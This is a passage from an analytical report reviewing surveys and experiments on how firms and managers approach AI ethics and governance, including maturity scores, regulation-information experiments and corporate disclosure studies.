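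Privacy was again a prominent concern. Several interviewees said they kept customers' personal data out of AI tools, and one firm also barred company secrets because "we simply can't say what happens to this information". UK managers would have recognised this concern, but these firms had turned it into a rule that staff could follow without a broader ethics policy.

The German interviewees said much more about transparency. One argued that readers should be told how a text was produced because they can't tell AI-written text from human writing. Another thought colleagues should know when someone had used AI in their work, since otherwise that person would seem to be doing better work on their own. Some firms already labelled AI-generated content.

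One interviewee also raised bias, saying that AI in recruitment systematically discriminates against women because of its training data. This was probably general knowledge rather than experience, because Schumacher found that none of the firms let AI pre-select applicants. Where firms used AI to write job descriptions, an employee checked the text.

These interviews are weak evidence that German managers think harder about ethics than British ones. Schumacher told participants the purpose of the study and asked specifically about ethical concerns, while DSIT's interviews were about AI adoption in general and asked about "safe" use. People who agreed to discuss AI ethics may also have been unusually interested in it. Consultants, who made up a large part of the German sample, told Schumacher that critically assessing information was already part of their daily work.

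Even among these interviewees, awareness of an issue often didn't lead to a policy. One interviewee, whose firm used a chatbot to write job advertisements, knew about bias in recruitment, but the firm had no guidelines. The interviewee said this was because it was still at an early stage of adopting AI. The firm planned to find out what AI could do and deal with ethical problems if they arose. Another firm had no uniform guidelines because "the AI doesn't make any decisions for us". That is a fair reason not to worry much about automated decisions, but a chatbot that only drafts text can still mislead a customer or receive data it shouldn't.

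Other firms had gone further, including one that had defined what it would and wouldn't use AI for. Its representative said this worked because the company was small. Schumacher concludes that the firms were aware of ethical concerns but did not prioritize them, and suggests that firms may give ethics less attention when they feel obliged to use AI. Interviewees in the UK study also felt this pressure, but neither study tested whether firms under more pressure are less careful.

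Much like the British interviewees, the German ones generally believed that AI would eliminate jobs, but far in the future and not in their own workplaces. Schumacher points out that almost half of the German interviewees were chief executives, who may see this differently from the staff whose work AI could replace.

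## Comparing firms at different levels of AI maturity

One of the people Schumacher interviewed in Germany said their firm had no AI guidelines because it was at an early stage of adoption. If that is the usual reason, firms should pay more attention to ethics as they gain experience with AI, and small firms' lack of rules would partly correct itself. Researchers can look for this pattern by comparing firms that use AI heavily with firms that use it little or not at all, but few surveys measure AI use and ethics separately.

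### Firms that call their AI successful

An early comparison seems to support the idea strongly. In July 2018 Forbes Insights surveyed 305 business leaders for the software company SAS, the consultancy Accenture and the chipmaker Intel. Digitalisation World's *Organisations are gearing up for more ethical and responsible use* gives separate results for firms that called their AI deployment successful and for other firms using AI:

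| Practice, 2018 | Called their AI successful | Other AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Training technologists in ethics | 92% | 48% |
| Reviewing AI's results at least weekly | 74% | 33% |
| Process for overriding questionable results | 43% | 28% |

These gaps are large, but they are between firms grouped by success with AI rather than maturity, and a firm can use AI for years with poor results. The grouping also depended on who answered. Among respondents below the top executives, 55% called their firm's AI efforts successful, compared with 38% of the top executives, so two people at the same firm could have put it in different groups.

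Even firms that called their AI successful often trained their technologists in ethics without giving them a way to act on it. Only 43% reported a process for overriding questionable results, and at least 49% provided the training but reported no such process.

A 2021 survey by the consultancy BCG gives more reason to doubt firms' ratings of themselves. According to BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity*, 55% of respondents overestimated how developed their responsible AI programme was. Fewer than half of the organisations that reported using AI at scale had a fully mature programme, so heavy use evidently didn't guarantee one. Maturity may still rise with experience, as the share could be even lower among firms that use AI less.

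### Governance work before a firm uses AI

Firms that have not started using AI are a useful test, because they can't have learned about ethics from their own experience with it. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. In *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025), 30% of respondents at organisations not using AI said their organisation was already working on AI governance. The 30% appears to leave out organisations that expected to start using AI within a year, which have their own row in the results:

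| | Not using AI | Expects to within a year | Uses AI (range across five purposes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on AI governance | 30% | 76% | 88–90% |
| Has an AI governance committee | 9% | 27% | 49–52% |
| At least somewhat confident of complying with the EU AI Act | 19% | 45% | 60–71% |

Most of the difference in governance work appears before organisations start using AI. Governance work is under way at 30% of organisations not using AI, 76% of those about to start, and 88% of those using it for data analysis. Experience with AI can't explain the gap between the first two groups, but planning to use it could.

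The prevalence of committees, by contrast, rises 18 points before adoption and about 23 after it. This fits Fuelle and Sentinella's case studies of seven companies, which often had a written policy while their use of AI was small and assigned dedicated staff only once AI became central to their strategy.

The survey did not follow organisations over time, and Fuelle and Sentinella say it can't show whether AI use or governance came first. The 30% figure is also imprecise, because the published percentages fit a group of 57 respondents, which would give a margin of error of about 12 points. For an organisation without AI, "working on AI governance" might mean writing a detailed plan or sending a memo to tell staff not to use ChatGPT.

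Few of these respondents resemble the owner of a small firm. They answered a privacy association's governance survey, and only 8% worked at organisations with fewer than 100 staff. Even among these respondents, 49% said poor understanding of compliance obligations within their organisation was a challenge, although 77% of organisations were working on governance.

### How large companies score on responsible AI

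*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scores. The researchers, from Stanford University and Accenture, surveyed 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024. The abstract mentions 20 industries and 19 regions, but the results cover 19 industries.

The sample favoured companies already interested in responsible AI. Every respondent was a senior executive with some knowledge of responsible AI decisions, at a company with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. The questionnaire, printed in an earlier version of the paper (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), ended early for anyone who saw no relevant AI risks and expected no AI regulation. Accenture's own analysis of the survey, *From compliance to confidence*, excluded companies with no responsible AI initiatives.

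Each company received two scores from 0 to 100. The organisational score covers topics such as leadership, training, risk management and purchasing. For each topic, the executive chose one of five descriptions worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the score is the average.

The operational score covers specific safeguards, such as testing a system's performance across demographic groups. A safeguard scored 100 if the company required it for all relevant AI systems and 0 if not. Executives answered only about safeguards against risks they had called relevant, and the score is again the average.

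| Level | Score | Companies at this level, organisational | Companies at this level, operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0–12.5 | 0% | 9.3% |
| Assessing | 12.5–37.5 | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Determined | 37.5–62.5 | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Managed | 62.5–87.5 | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| Optimized | 87.5–100 | 8.9% | 0.8% |

Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies are better at planning responsible AI than at carrying it out. That is probably true, but the scoring exaggerates the gap. A company that is still rolling out a structured way to identify risks gets 50 points on the organisational scale, while a company that is still rolling out tests for bias gets none on the operational scale. A company halfway through rolling out everything could therefore be at the middle organisational level and the lowest operational one.

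Accenture's infographic *From Compliance To Confidence* (2024) sorts the companies differently again, using a single scale with four stages. It found that 8% had established principles, 78% had built a programme, 14% had put responsible AI into practice, and none had reached the top stage. How mature these companies appear depends a good deal on which scale is used.

North America and Asia had the highest average organisational scores, with Singapore and Japan particularly strong, and Latin America had the lowest. Average operational scores were similar in all regions, although Latin America had the largest share of companies with no safeguard fully in place.

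Healthcare and life sciences did well on the organisational score, while natural resources and utilities did worse. In life sciences, 84% of companies were at the top two organisational levels but none were at the top two operational levels. Banks varied widely, with 15% at the lowest operational level and 17% at the top two, the largest share of any industry. These percentages are rough because there were only about 50 companies per industry.

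Reuel and colleagues asked companies about their revenue and how many AI systems they used, from none to 21 or more, but did not publish scores by company size or report whether heavier users scored higher. They also asked how developed each company's AI strategy was, but some of the question's answers mention governance and responsible use of data, so it would not have measured AI use separately from ethics. The survey therefore provides a lot of information about responsible AI maturity in large companies but very little evidence on whether it grows with AI maturity.

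### Why heavier users might pay more attention to ethics

If a survey finds that managers at firms with more AI know more about ethics, they may have learned it from using AI. Several other causes would produce the same result.

Large firms may simply have more of both. In this invented example, a researcher asks managers at 400 firms whether they have heard of a particular AI ethics framework:

| Invented figures: managers who know the framework | Low AI maturity | High AI maturity |
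|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 32 of 160 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Large firms | 24 of 40 (60%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| All firms | 56 of 200 (28%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |

Awareness of AI ethics frameworks is 52% in firms with more AI maturity and 28% in firms with less. This is because most of the mature firms are large, and large firms are more likely to employ someone who reads about frameworks. Among firms of the same size, awareness doesn't rise with maturity. Awareness among small firms would stay at 20% if they started using more AI.

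The IAPP survey gives a rough idea of how much size matters. Its published breakdowns imply that about 46% of organisations with fewer than 100 staff were working on AI governance, compared with about 94% of those with 25,000 or more. If governance work depended only on size, then given the mix of sizes in each group, about 67% of organisations not using AI would be doing it, compared with about 80% of those using AI for data analysis.

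Size could therefore explain 13 or 14 points of the 58-point gap between these groups. This is probably an overestimate, because larger organisations also use more AI, and the calculation attributes any effect of that use to size. Unlike in the invented example, then, the association remains after accounting for size. Sector and regulation may explain some of the remaining gap, as may the fact that an organisation without AI has little to govern.

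Regulated firms often have compliance staff before they have much AI. At Mastercard, one of the companies in the IAPP case studies, AI governance grew out of the privacy and data strategy teams, which had worked together to comply with the EU's data protection law. A company like that can add questions about AI to its existing risk assessments, whereas a small retailer has to start from scratch.

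Reuel and colleagues' numbers suggest that companies more exposed to AI regulation scored higher. Their paper reports that these companies scored lower, which seems to contradict this explanation. But the answers to their question about regulation run from 1 (already subject to it) through 4 (not expecting any) to 5 (unsure). If they used these codes as printed, a negative slope means that companies further from regulation scored lower.

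It is possible to check whether they reversed the codes first, because a regression line always passes through the averages of the data. Another of their regressions implies an average organisational score of about 69.9. With the printed codes, the average answer is about 2.34, and the regulation line gives

74.95 − 2.13 × 2.34 ≈ 70.0

If the codes were reversed, the average answer would be about 3.66 and the line would give about 67, which doesn't fit. Companies already subject to AI regulation therefore probably scored about six points higher than those expecting none (3 × 2.13 = 6.4). The difference is modest, but it is what one would expect if regulation encourages firms to build up governance.

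Some associations come from how researchers define maturity. For its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 and rated their responsible AI maturity from 1 to 4. The average was 2.6 where a specialised AI governance role or an audit and ethics team was clearly responsible, and 1.8 where nobody was. But governance is one of the five dimensions in the rating, so appointing someone to be responsible may in itself raise a company's score.

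A similar problem affects claims that governance helps firms expand their use of AI. Accenture (2026) surveyed 510 business leaders in the UK and Ireland and found that organisations acting in five areas were over four times as likely to scale AI successfully as those focusing on one. Safety and security is one of the five areas, but so is connecting data and systems, so the comparison can't separate the effect of governance from that of better data.

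Firms may also learn from their own mistakes. One of the British firms DSIT interviewed had learned that AI-drafted emails could cause trouble over refunds. Surveys are less helpful here because they give very different figures for how common problems are. EY (2025) found that 99% of the large organisations it surveyed had lost money because of AI-related risks, while only 8% of organisations in McKinsey's survey reported an AI incident, so the two surveys must be measuring very different things. EY's survey also includes almost no organisations without losses to compare with the rest.

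Finally, careful firms may get better results from AI and so use more of it. EY found that respondents whose organisations monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. But organisations that can afford real-time monitoring probably differ from others in many ways. McKinsey similarly found higher maturity and greater benefits at organisations investing $25 million or more in responsible AI. Few small companies could spend that much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives figures from the same survey: 41% of companies with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to invest $25 million or more, while most companies with less than $1 billion in revenue expected to spend less than $5 million.

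In *Responsible AI Management*, Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz surveyed US companies in 2023 and found that those with more developed programmes reported more value from them. Respondents' general enthusiasm could also explain this link, since people who believe in responsible AI may report benefits because they expect them. Even respondents who called their company's programme non-existent reported getting at least a little value from it.

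### Evidence against a steady rise

McKinsey's two surveys, about a year apart, are the closest thing to a follow-up of the study by Reuel and colleagues, although they use a different scale and presumably reached different companies. If awareness of ethics grows with maturity, both should have increased between the surveys. The average maturity rating rose from 2.0 to 2.3, though the two ratings are not strictly comparable because McKinsey added a dimension for AI agents in the second survey. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%.

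Concern about several ethical issues fell over the same period, as the figures from Stanford HAI show:

| Risk | Considered relevant, first survey | Considered relevant, second survey | Actively reducing it, first survey | Actively reducing it, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 53% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 60% | 54% | 46% | 44% |
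| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 26% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 29% | 22% |

If the first survey was about as large as the second, most of the falls could be chance. The seven-point fall in the share of organisations working to reduce unfairness is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but with more than a dozen risks compared, the largest fall could still be chance. The rises for inaccuracy and cybersecurity are less likely to be. As companies develop their programmes, they may concentrate on failures that quickly hurt the company itself, like the small British firms that worried about leaked files and wrong answers. The share of organisations that cited the OECD's principles as an influence also fell, from 21% to 16%.

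In the study by Reuel and colleagues, companies whose executives named more AI risks did not have noticeably higher organisational scores. Their operational scores were slightly lower, by about 0.65 points for each extra risk, possibly because the survey asked these executives about more safeguards, including some that few companies have. The number of risks named is only a rough measure of awareness, but the result does not support the idea that awareness and practice develop together.

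Company size doesn't guarantee progress either. Hirsch and colleagues' survey, which excluded companies that didn't use AI, received only 75 usable responses, about 80% of them from companies with at least 1,000 staff. 14% of respondents said their company had no responsible AI programme, 41% said it was just getting started, 36% said it was developing, and 10% said it was well established. 63% said their company made judgement calls about AI ethics in an "ad hoc" rather than "systematic" way.

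Larger companies were about as likely as smaller ones to give that answer, but the survey had so few responses that it could easily have missed a real difference. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that companies with developed programmes were more willing to respond, in which case the typical company was even less advanced than the respondents. In UK government figures, medium-sized firms reported less checking of AI output than either micro or large ones.

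In some sectors, governance seems to develop before AI is widely used. SAS commissioned a survey of more than 1,600 leaders of small and midsize businesses in 28 countries. EngineerIT's *The majority of SMBs remain in the early stages of AI maturity* reports that nearly 70% were in the two earliest of four stages of AI maturity. Banks were ahead on AI strategy and governance, but most still struggled to extend pilots across the organisation. Government bodies had strong planning and oversight, but old computer systems slowed their use of AI. Both sectors answer to regulators or the public, which could explain why they develop governance first.

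### A study that could settle the question

Testing whether experience with AI makes managers more aware of ethics would require a panel study, in which researchers question the same firms repeatedly. It should start with firms that don't use AI yet and include many with fewer than 50 staff. Every six months for about three years, the researchers would record which tasks the firm used AI for and how many staff used it. They would separately test what the manager knew, ask an employee the same questions, and check a sample of the firm's work for signs of human review. They would also note any mistakes, new regulations or new compliance staff since the last visit.

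The analysis would compare each firm with its own past. For firm *i* at time *t*, a simple version is

awarenessᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *β* × (AI use)ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + error

Here *a*ᵢ stands for everything about the firm that stays the same, such as its sector or an unusually conscientious owner, and *b*ₜ stands for changes that affect all firms at once, such as news coverage of the AI Act. If *β* is positive, awareness tends to be higher after a firm has used more AI than usual. The researchers would then reverse the analysis to test whether awareness predicts later use.

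| Explanation | What the panel would show |
|---|---|
| Using AI teaches managers about ethics | Awareness rises after AI use does, especially after a mistake |
| Compliance staff or regulation raise awareness | Awareness rises after a firm hires such staff or a law begins to apply, even if its AI use stays the same |
| Careful firms adopt more successfully | Firms that knew more at the start expand their AI use more later |
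| The maturity scale already includes ethics | The association shrinks when researchers measure AI use alone |

A panel of 1,500 firms that don't yet use AI could be large enough to detect a ten-point difference between those that start using it and those that don't. The share of UK firms using AI rose from 16% to 32% between the two government surveys. If none of the earlier users stopped, about one in five non-users started in roughly a year (16 ÷ 84). At that rate, about 285 firms in the panel would start using AI in the first year. If 30% of them learned about a framework during that year, compared with 20% of the remaining firms, the difference would have a margin of error of about six points.

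A manager who is asked the same questions about ethics in every round of interviews may look up the answers, so the researchers should also interview some new firms each time as a comparison. Firms that never check their AI's output may also be more likely to drop out of the study. And if a firm hires a data protection officer in the same month that it buys an AI tool, the researchers can't easily tell which change affected the manager's views. A lottery for subsidised AI subscriptions would help with that, because chance would decide which firms started early.

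## Randomised experiments on what managers are told

Researchers can also randomly assign half of a group of managers to read about AI law and the other half to read a neutral text. The halves should be alike in firm size, enthusiasm for AI and everything else, apart from chance differences that shrink as the group grows. If their later answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference.

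A survey taken at one moment can't establish cause and effect. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), for example, relates product managers' responsible AI practices to conditions at their workplaces, but managers who care about ethics may have chosen workplaces with those conditions.

Experiments are rare in this field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* covers 161 studies of practitioners, of which 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

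### Information about regulation

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022; in print 2024) reports the most relevant experiment. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version by the same four researchers, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), and may differ from the published ones.

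The researchers recruited managers online in August 2019. They kept 1,245 who worked at US firms with at least 50 staff in healthcare, transport or retail. Everyone read an opening paragraph about the benefits of AI to early adopters. The second paragraph depended on the group, each of about 250 managers:

| Group | Subject of the second paragraph |
|---|---|
| Control | The need to think about strategy, transparency, biased data, safety and privacy, with no mention of law |
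| General AI law | The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make firms disclose their use of AI and report its effects on safety, fairness and privacy |
| Industry regulator | Healthcare: plans to approve AI products before sale. Transport: removing barriers to self-driving vehicles. Retail: hearings likely to lead to disclosure duties |
| Existing law | Liability for negligent use of AI, and for hiring or firing decisions made with it |
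| Privacy law | California's new duty to disclose how firms use and store personal data |

Managers then rated the importance of five ethical issues. The control text had already named all of them except layoffs, so the experiment measures what information about regulation adds to a reminder about ethics, not the effect of the reminder itself.

### Which concerns rose

The table shows how much each text changed managers' concern compared with the control group, in standard deviations. Standard errors are in brackets, and an asterisk marks effects that pass the usual significance test.

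| Text | Layoffs and labour | Bias | Safety | Privacy | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | 0.07 (0.09) | 0.04 (0.08) | 0.24* (0.09) | 0.01 (0.08) | 0.04 (0.08) |
| Industry regulator | 0.04 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.09) | 0.30* (0.10) | 0.09 (0.10) | 0.22* (0.10) |
| Existing law | 0.08 (0.11) | 0.01 (0.11) | 0.25* (0.10) | 0.22* (0.09) | 0.16 (0.09) |
| Privacy law | 0.15 (0.10) | 0.13 (0.11) | 0.19* (0.10) | 0.23* (0.11) | 0.16 (0.10) |

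Concern about safety was the only outcome that rose with every text. The text about the general law had a modest effect of 0.24 on this concern. A randomly chosen manager who read that text would be more concerned about safety than one from the control group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the text had no effect.

The four safety results all use the same control group, so they don't independently confirm each other. If those managers happened to care unusually little about safety, all four estimates would be too high. With 20 comparisons, about one should pass the test by chance. Seven passed, but only the regulator's effect on safety would survive the strictest common correction for multiple tests.

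In these figures, none of the texts clearly raised managers' concern about labour or bias, although the published abstract lists bias among the issues that managers came to see as more important.

Managers who read the general-law text, which named bias and privacy, did not become noticeably more concerned about either, while those who read the privacy text became more concerned about safety, which it did not mention. Managers were therefore not simply repeating what they had read. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* suggests that they respond more readily to concrete harms such as accidents.

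When asked who was mainly responsible for ethical issues with AI at their firm, 39% of respondents chose managers and 21% chose the companies that sell AI packages. The texts made little difference to these answers.

### Plans to adopt and spend

Managers also estimated how many business processes would use AI in the following year, from none to ten or more. The average was 3.4. They then divided an imaginary AI budget among six purposes, including developing an AI strategy.

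| Text | Change in number of processes (95% interval) | Change in budget share for AI strategy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| General AI law | −0.55 (−1.06 to −0.04) | +3.0 (0.6 to 5.4) |
| Industry regulator | −0.39 (−0.87 to 0.10) | +2.2 (−0.1 to 4.6) |
| Existing law | −0.62 (−1.10 to −0.14) | +2.7 (0.0 to 5.5) |
| Privacy law | −0.44 (−0.83 to −0.06) | +0.4 (−2.0 to 2.8) |

Planned adoption fell by between 11% and 18% of the average, though the intervals are wide and the regulator text's effect could be zero. The privacy result also depends on adjusting for the managers' characteristics. Without that adjustment, the estimate is −0.30 and isn't statistically significant.

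Lee and colleagues conclude that industry-specific regulation deters adoption less than a general law does. The evidence for this is weak, since the two estimates differ by only 0.17 of a process, less than the standard error of either. The regulator group also combines three very different texts. The retail text reduced planned adoption by about a fifth, the healthcare text hardly changed it, and the transport text, which described a regulator trying to remove barriers, had no clear effect.

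The total AI budget did not clearly change. The extra money for strategy seems to have come mostly from the budgets for training staff and buying AI packages, but none of those reductions is statistically significant.

Brookings describes the overall result as a trade-off between ethical awareness and adoption. On average, the texts made managers more concerned about ethics and reduced their plans to adopt AI, but the experiment doesn't show that the managers who became more concerned were the ones who reduced their plans. It also can't show which uses they dropped. A manager who gave up ranking job applicants with AI counts the same as one who gave up forecasting stock levels, and nobody asked whether managers would keep a tool but add safeguards.

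### Whether the results apply to firms new to AI

The texts seem to have deterred smaller firms more. At firms with revenue under $10 million, about half the sample, planned adoption fell by 16% to 21%, compared with 2% to 11% at larger firms. By a rough calculation, none of the four differences between small and large firms is statistically significant, although the one for privacy law comes close.

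Part of the effect on small firms may come from a misunderstanding. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have applied to firms with at least $50 million in revenue or personal data on more than a million consumers. The text shown to managers left out these thresholds and gave 2020 as the expected start date, but the Act was still a proposal in 2022. Many small-firm managers were therefore reacting to a law that would probably have exempted them. European owners who don't know whether the EU AI Act affects them could make the same mistake.

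There are no separate results for firms without AI. Between 72% and 77% of the managers said their firm already used each of three technologies: computer vision, language processing and machine learning. Even in the recent executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 78% of US firms used any AI, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. The managers in 2019 must have worked at unusually advanced firms or counted AI use generously.

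The researchers also excluded firms with fewer than 50 staff, which supplied about a third of the 2,610 original responses. If those respondents completed the questionnaire, a new analysis could show how managers at these smaller firms reacted.

The experiment predates the use of generative AI at work. In 2019, adopting AI usually required a manager's approval, so a worried manager could stop it. Employees can now use a free chatbot without asking anyone. Many managers have also read about AI law in the news since then, so reading another paragraph about it might change their answers less.

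Even in 2019, managers' stated intentions were only a rough guide to what they would buy. They took about seven minutes to complete the survey, and lowering their estimate from four processes to three had no consequences for them. A real decision also depends on price, colleagues and the supplier's sales staff, and by then the manager may have forgotten the text. To measure the effect on deployment, researchers would have to check a year later what each firm had bought.

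### Arguments about bias

In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) found that ethical arguments can also change what managers recommend. Their two experiments involved about 1,000 US adults with management experience, who considered software for screening job applicants and for setting business loan rates. In the hiring case, participants learned that 71% of the people the software recommended for technical jobs were men.

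In the first experiment, a third of participants read an essay arguing that bias in AI is unavoidable, a third read one arguing that algorithms can be less biased than people, and the rest read neither. The first essay lowered recommendations to adopt by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.11). The second raised them by 0.19 (standard error 0.11), which could be due to chance, but the difference between the two essays is far too large to be due to chance. Readers of the first essay also thought lawsuits were more likely than readers of the second did.

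Some participants also saw figures for the existing human process, which was more unequal than the software. Seeing these figures raised recommendations by 0.65 standard deviations compared with participants who didn't see them, more than either essay did. A manager who rejects AI on ethical grounds may therefore be unknowingly choosing a less fair process, so lower adoption isn't necessarily a sign of better ethics.

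The second experiment tested whether scientific presentation makes an expert's report more persuasive. Cowgill and colleagues write that mathematical notation and a physicist's name raised recommendations by 0.27 standard deviations when the report favoured AI, but in their results 0.27 is the difference between the effects on favourable and unfavourable reports. The presentation lowered yes-or-no recommendations by 0.21 when the report was unfavourable, so it raised them by 0.27 − 0.21 = 0.06 when the report was favourable, which could easily be chance.

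These were imaginary decisions at a large technology company and a large bank. Fewer than half of the participants said their work involved, or could involve, such decisions.

### Telling managers that staff used ChatGPT

*GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a consulting firm that had not adopted ChatGPT company-wide and was in that respect closer to an early-stage firm. Two master's students wrote four research briefs for fictitious clients without AI, then revised them with ChatGPT. Ninety-two managers rated both versions of one or more briefs. The researchers assigned managers to rooms at random and told only those in some rooms which version involved ChatGPT.

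Managers who didn't know whether a brief involved ChatGPT couldn't tell whether it did, suspecting ChatGPT in 78% of the briefs that involved it and 73% of those that did not. They also rated the ChatGPT versions about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, although some of the improvement may come from the extra round of revision.

Disclosure didn't noticeably change managers' average willingness to let analysts use ChatGPT, but it seemed to reassure the more worried ones. Managers who saw a greater risk of false information or leaks were less willing to allow ChatGPT only when there was no disclosure.

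However, disclosure worked against the analysts. Managers who knew the source estimated that the ChatGPT versions had taken about a quarter fewer hours than the originals, when they had taken longer. A firm that requires staff to disclose AI use, as the principle of transparency suggests, may therefore give them a reason to hide it unless managers also credit them for the work. The study covers one firm, and anything unusual in a training room could have affected everyone there.

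### A professional code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, publishes a code of ethics for computing professionals. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code's effect on 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The control group read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The other group read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text.

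Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' responses to any of the dilemmas.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars pollute less during official tests. Of the professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 of 49 (43%) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) in the control group. (The published counts label the choices only A and B. These figures take A to mean willing, because only that reading is consistent with the students' results.) The margin of error on this difference is about 19 points, so the code of ethics could have had any effect from reducing willingness by 13 points to increasing it by 24.

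None of the 19 students who recognised the scandal would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that examples from the news may influence developers more than a code does. But knowledge of the scandal wasn't randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may already be more careful. McNamara and colleagues also cite more encouraging earlier research on codes in other fields, with six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no significant effect.

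### Why law and codes are hard to compare

The two experiments do not establish that managers respond to law and ignore principles. In the regulation experiment, managers said how important an issue was, while in the ACM experiment, developers said what they would do, and it is easier to call safety "very important" than to refuse an instruction. The ACM code also covers computing in general rather than AI, and the control group in that experiment had already read that the company valued ethics.

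The ACM experiment was also much smaller. Suppose the code had an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, the same as the general-law text had on concern about safety. With 49 and 56 professionals, the standard error would be

√(1/49 + 1/56) ≈ 0.20

The experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual level of statistical significance.

A direct comparison would describe the same duty to managers in different ways. One group could read that the law requires firms to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, another that a trade association's code recommends it, and a third nothing about it. With about 400 managers in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They could then visit the firms' websites a few months later to see which chatbots had a notice.

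### An experiment that measured what people built

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested how ethics guidance affects actual work. About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them at a university bootcamp, wrote programs to predict people's maths scores from biographical details. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive representative data, unrepresentative data, unrepresentative data with a reminder about bias, or unrepresentative data with both the reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting the problem. They then tested the programs on 20,000 people.

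The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the paper reduced bias, but most of those given it didn't follow its advice, and their group's programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Unrepresentative data caused most of the bias, and a firm that buys its AI ready-made can't change the data it was trained on.

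## Checking stated commitments against what firms do

Finding out whether firms keep their commitments on AI ethics requires measuring both commitment and practice at the same firms. Most studies that have tried this rely on company publications or managers' answers for both, so they compare a firm's general statements with its more specific ones.

Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's written policy and what happens, and it has two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, staff don't carry out the policy. For example, a letting agency promises that a person reads every AI-drafted reply to a tenant, but on busy days nobody reads them. In means–ends decoupling, staff carry out the policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose. Someone at the agency might read every reply but not know tenancy law well enough to notice a wrong notice period.

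Means–ends decoupling is harder to detect, because a researcher would have to test the replies themselves, not just ask whether someone read them. Dotan and colleagues acknowledge that their maturity questionnaire scores a firm's processes rather than results such as the fairness of its systems, so a firm could score well and still do harm. The studies below have the same limitation, because they count policies, roles and safeguards but don't measure harm to customers or job applicants.

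### What large companies disclose

In 2022, 76% of large companies reported AI ethics commitments, AI ethics staff or "thought leadership" (public advocacy on the subject). Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of AI incidents. Dotan and colleagues' paper on the NIST framework quotes these figures from *Evaluating AI Governance* (2024), a report on companies' public disclosures that Dotan wrote with five other people.

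The 76% is high partly because a company counted if it did any one of the three activities. If the three were equally common and unrelated, each would need to occur at only 38% of companies to reach that total (1 − 0.62³ ≈ 0.76). They probably overlap, so the real shares are likely higher, but the 76% doesn't show how many companies had made commitments. The 9% and 2% each describe a single kind of record.

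Companies also have more reason to publish principles than a list of their AI's failures, so the 2% that told the public about an incident log may not be the only ones that keep one.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study of 2,972 companies, chosen mainly for their size and their sector's exposure to AI-related risks to workers and human rights. A language model read each company's reports, policies and web pages and filled in a questionnaire, recording an answer only where the text was explicit. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

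| What companies reported | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| Team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment of AI | 28% |
| Adherence to an AI governance framework | 13% |
| Policy that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

(One panel of the report gives 28.7% for adherence to a framework, but only 13% fits the text and the sector figures.)

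Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO treat silence as "insufficient information", not as a "no". This is the right approach, but it makes the low percentages minimums. If only one in ten companies with a register of AI models mentions it publicly, the true share with a register is 27%. The method can also overstate what companies do, because the language model would record a published policy even if the company ignored it.

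The rules for counting disclosures can also change the results a lot. ISS Governance's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that only 245 of 3,048 US companies (8%) disclosed board-level oversight of AI, compared with the 40% above. The 40% figure includes oversight by committees and probably comes from larger companies, but these differences may not explain a fivefold gap.

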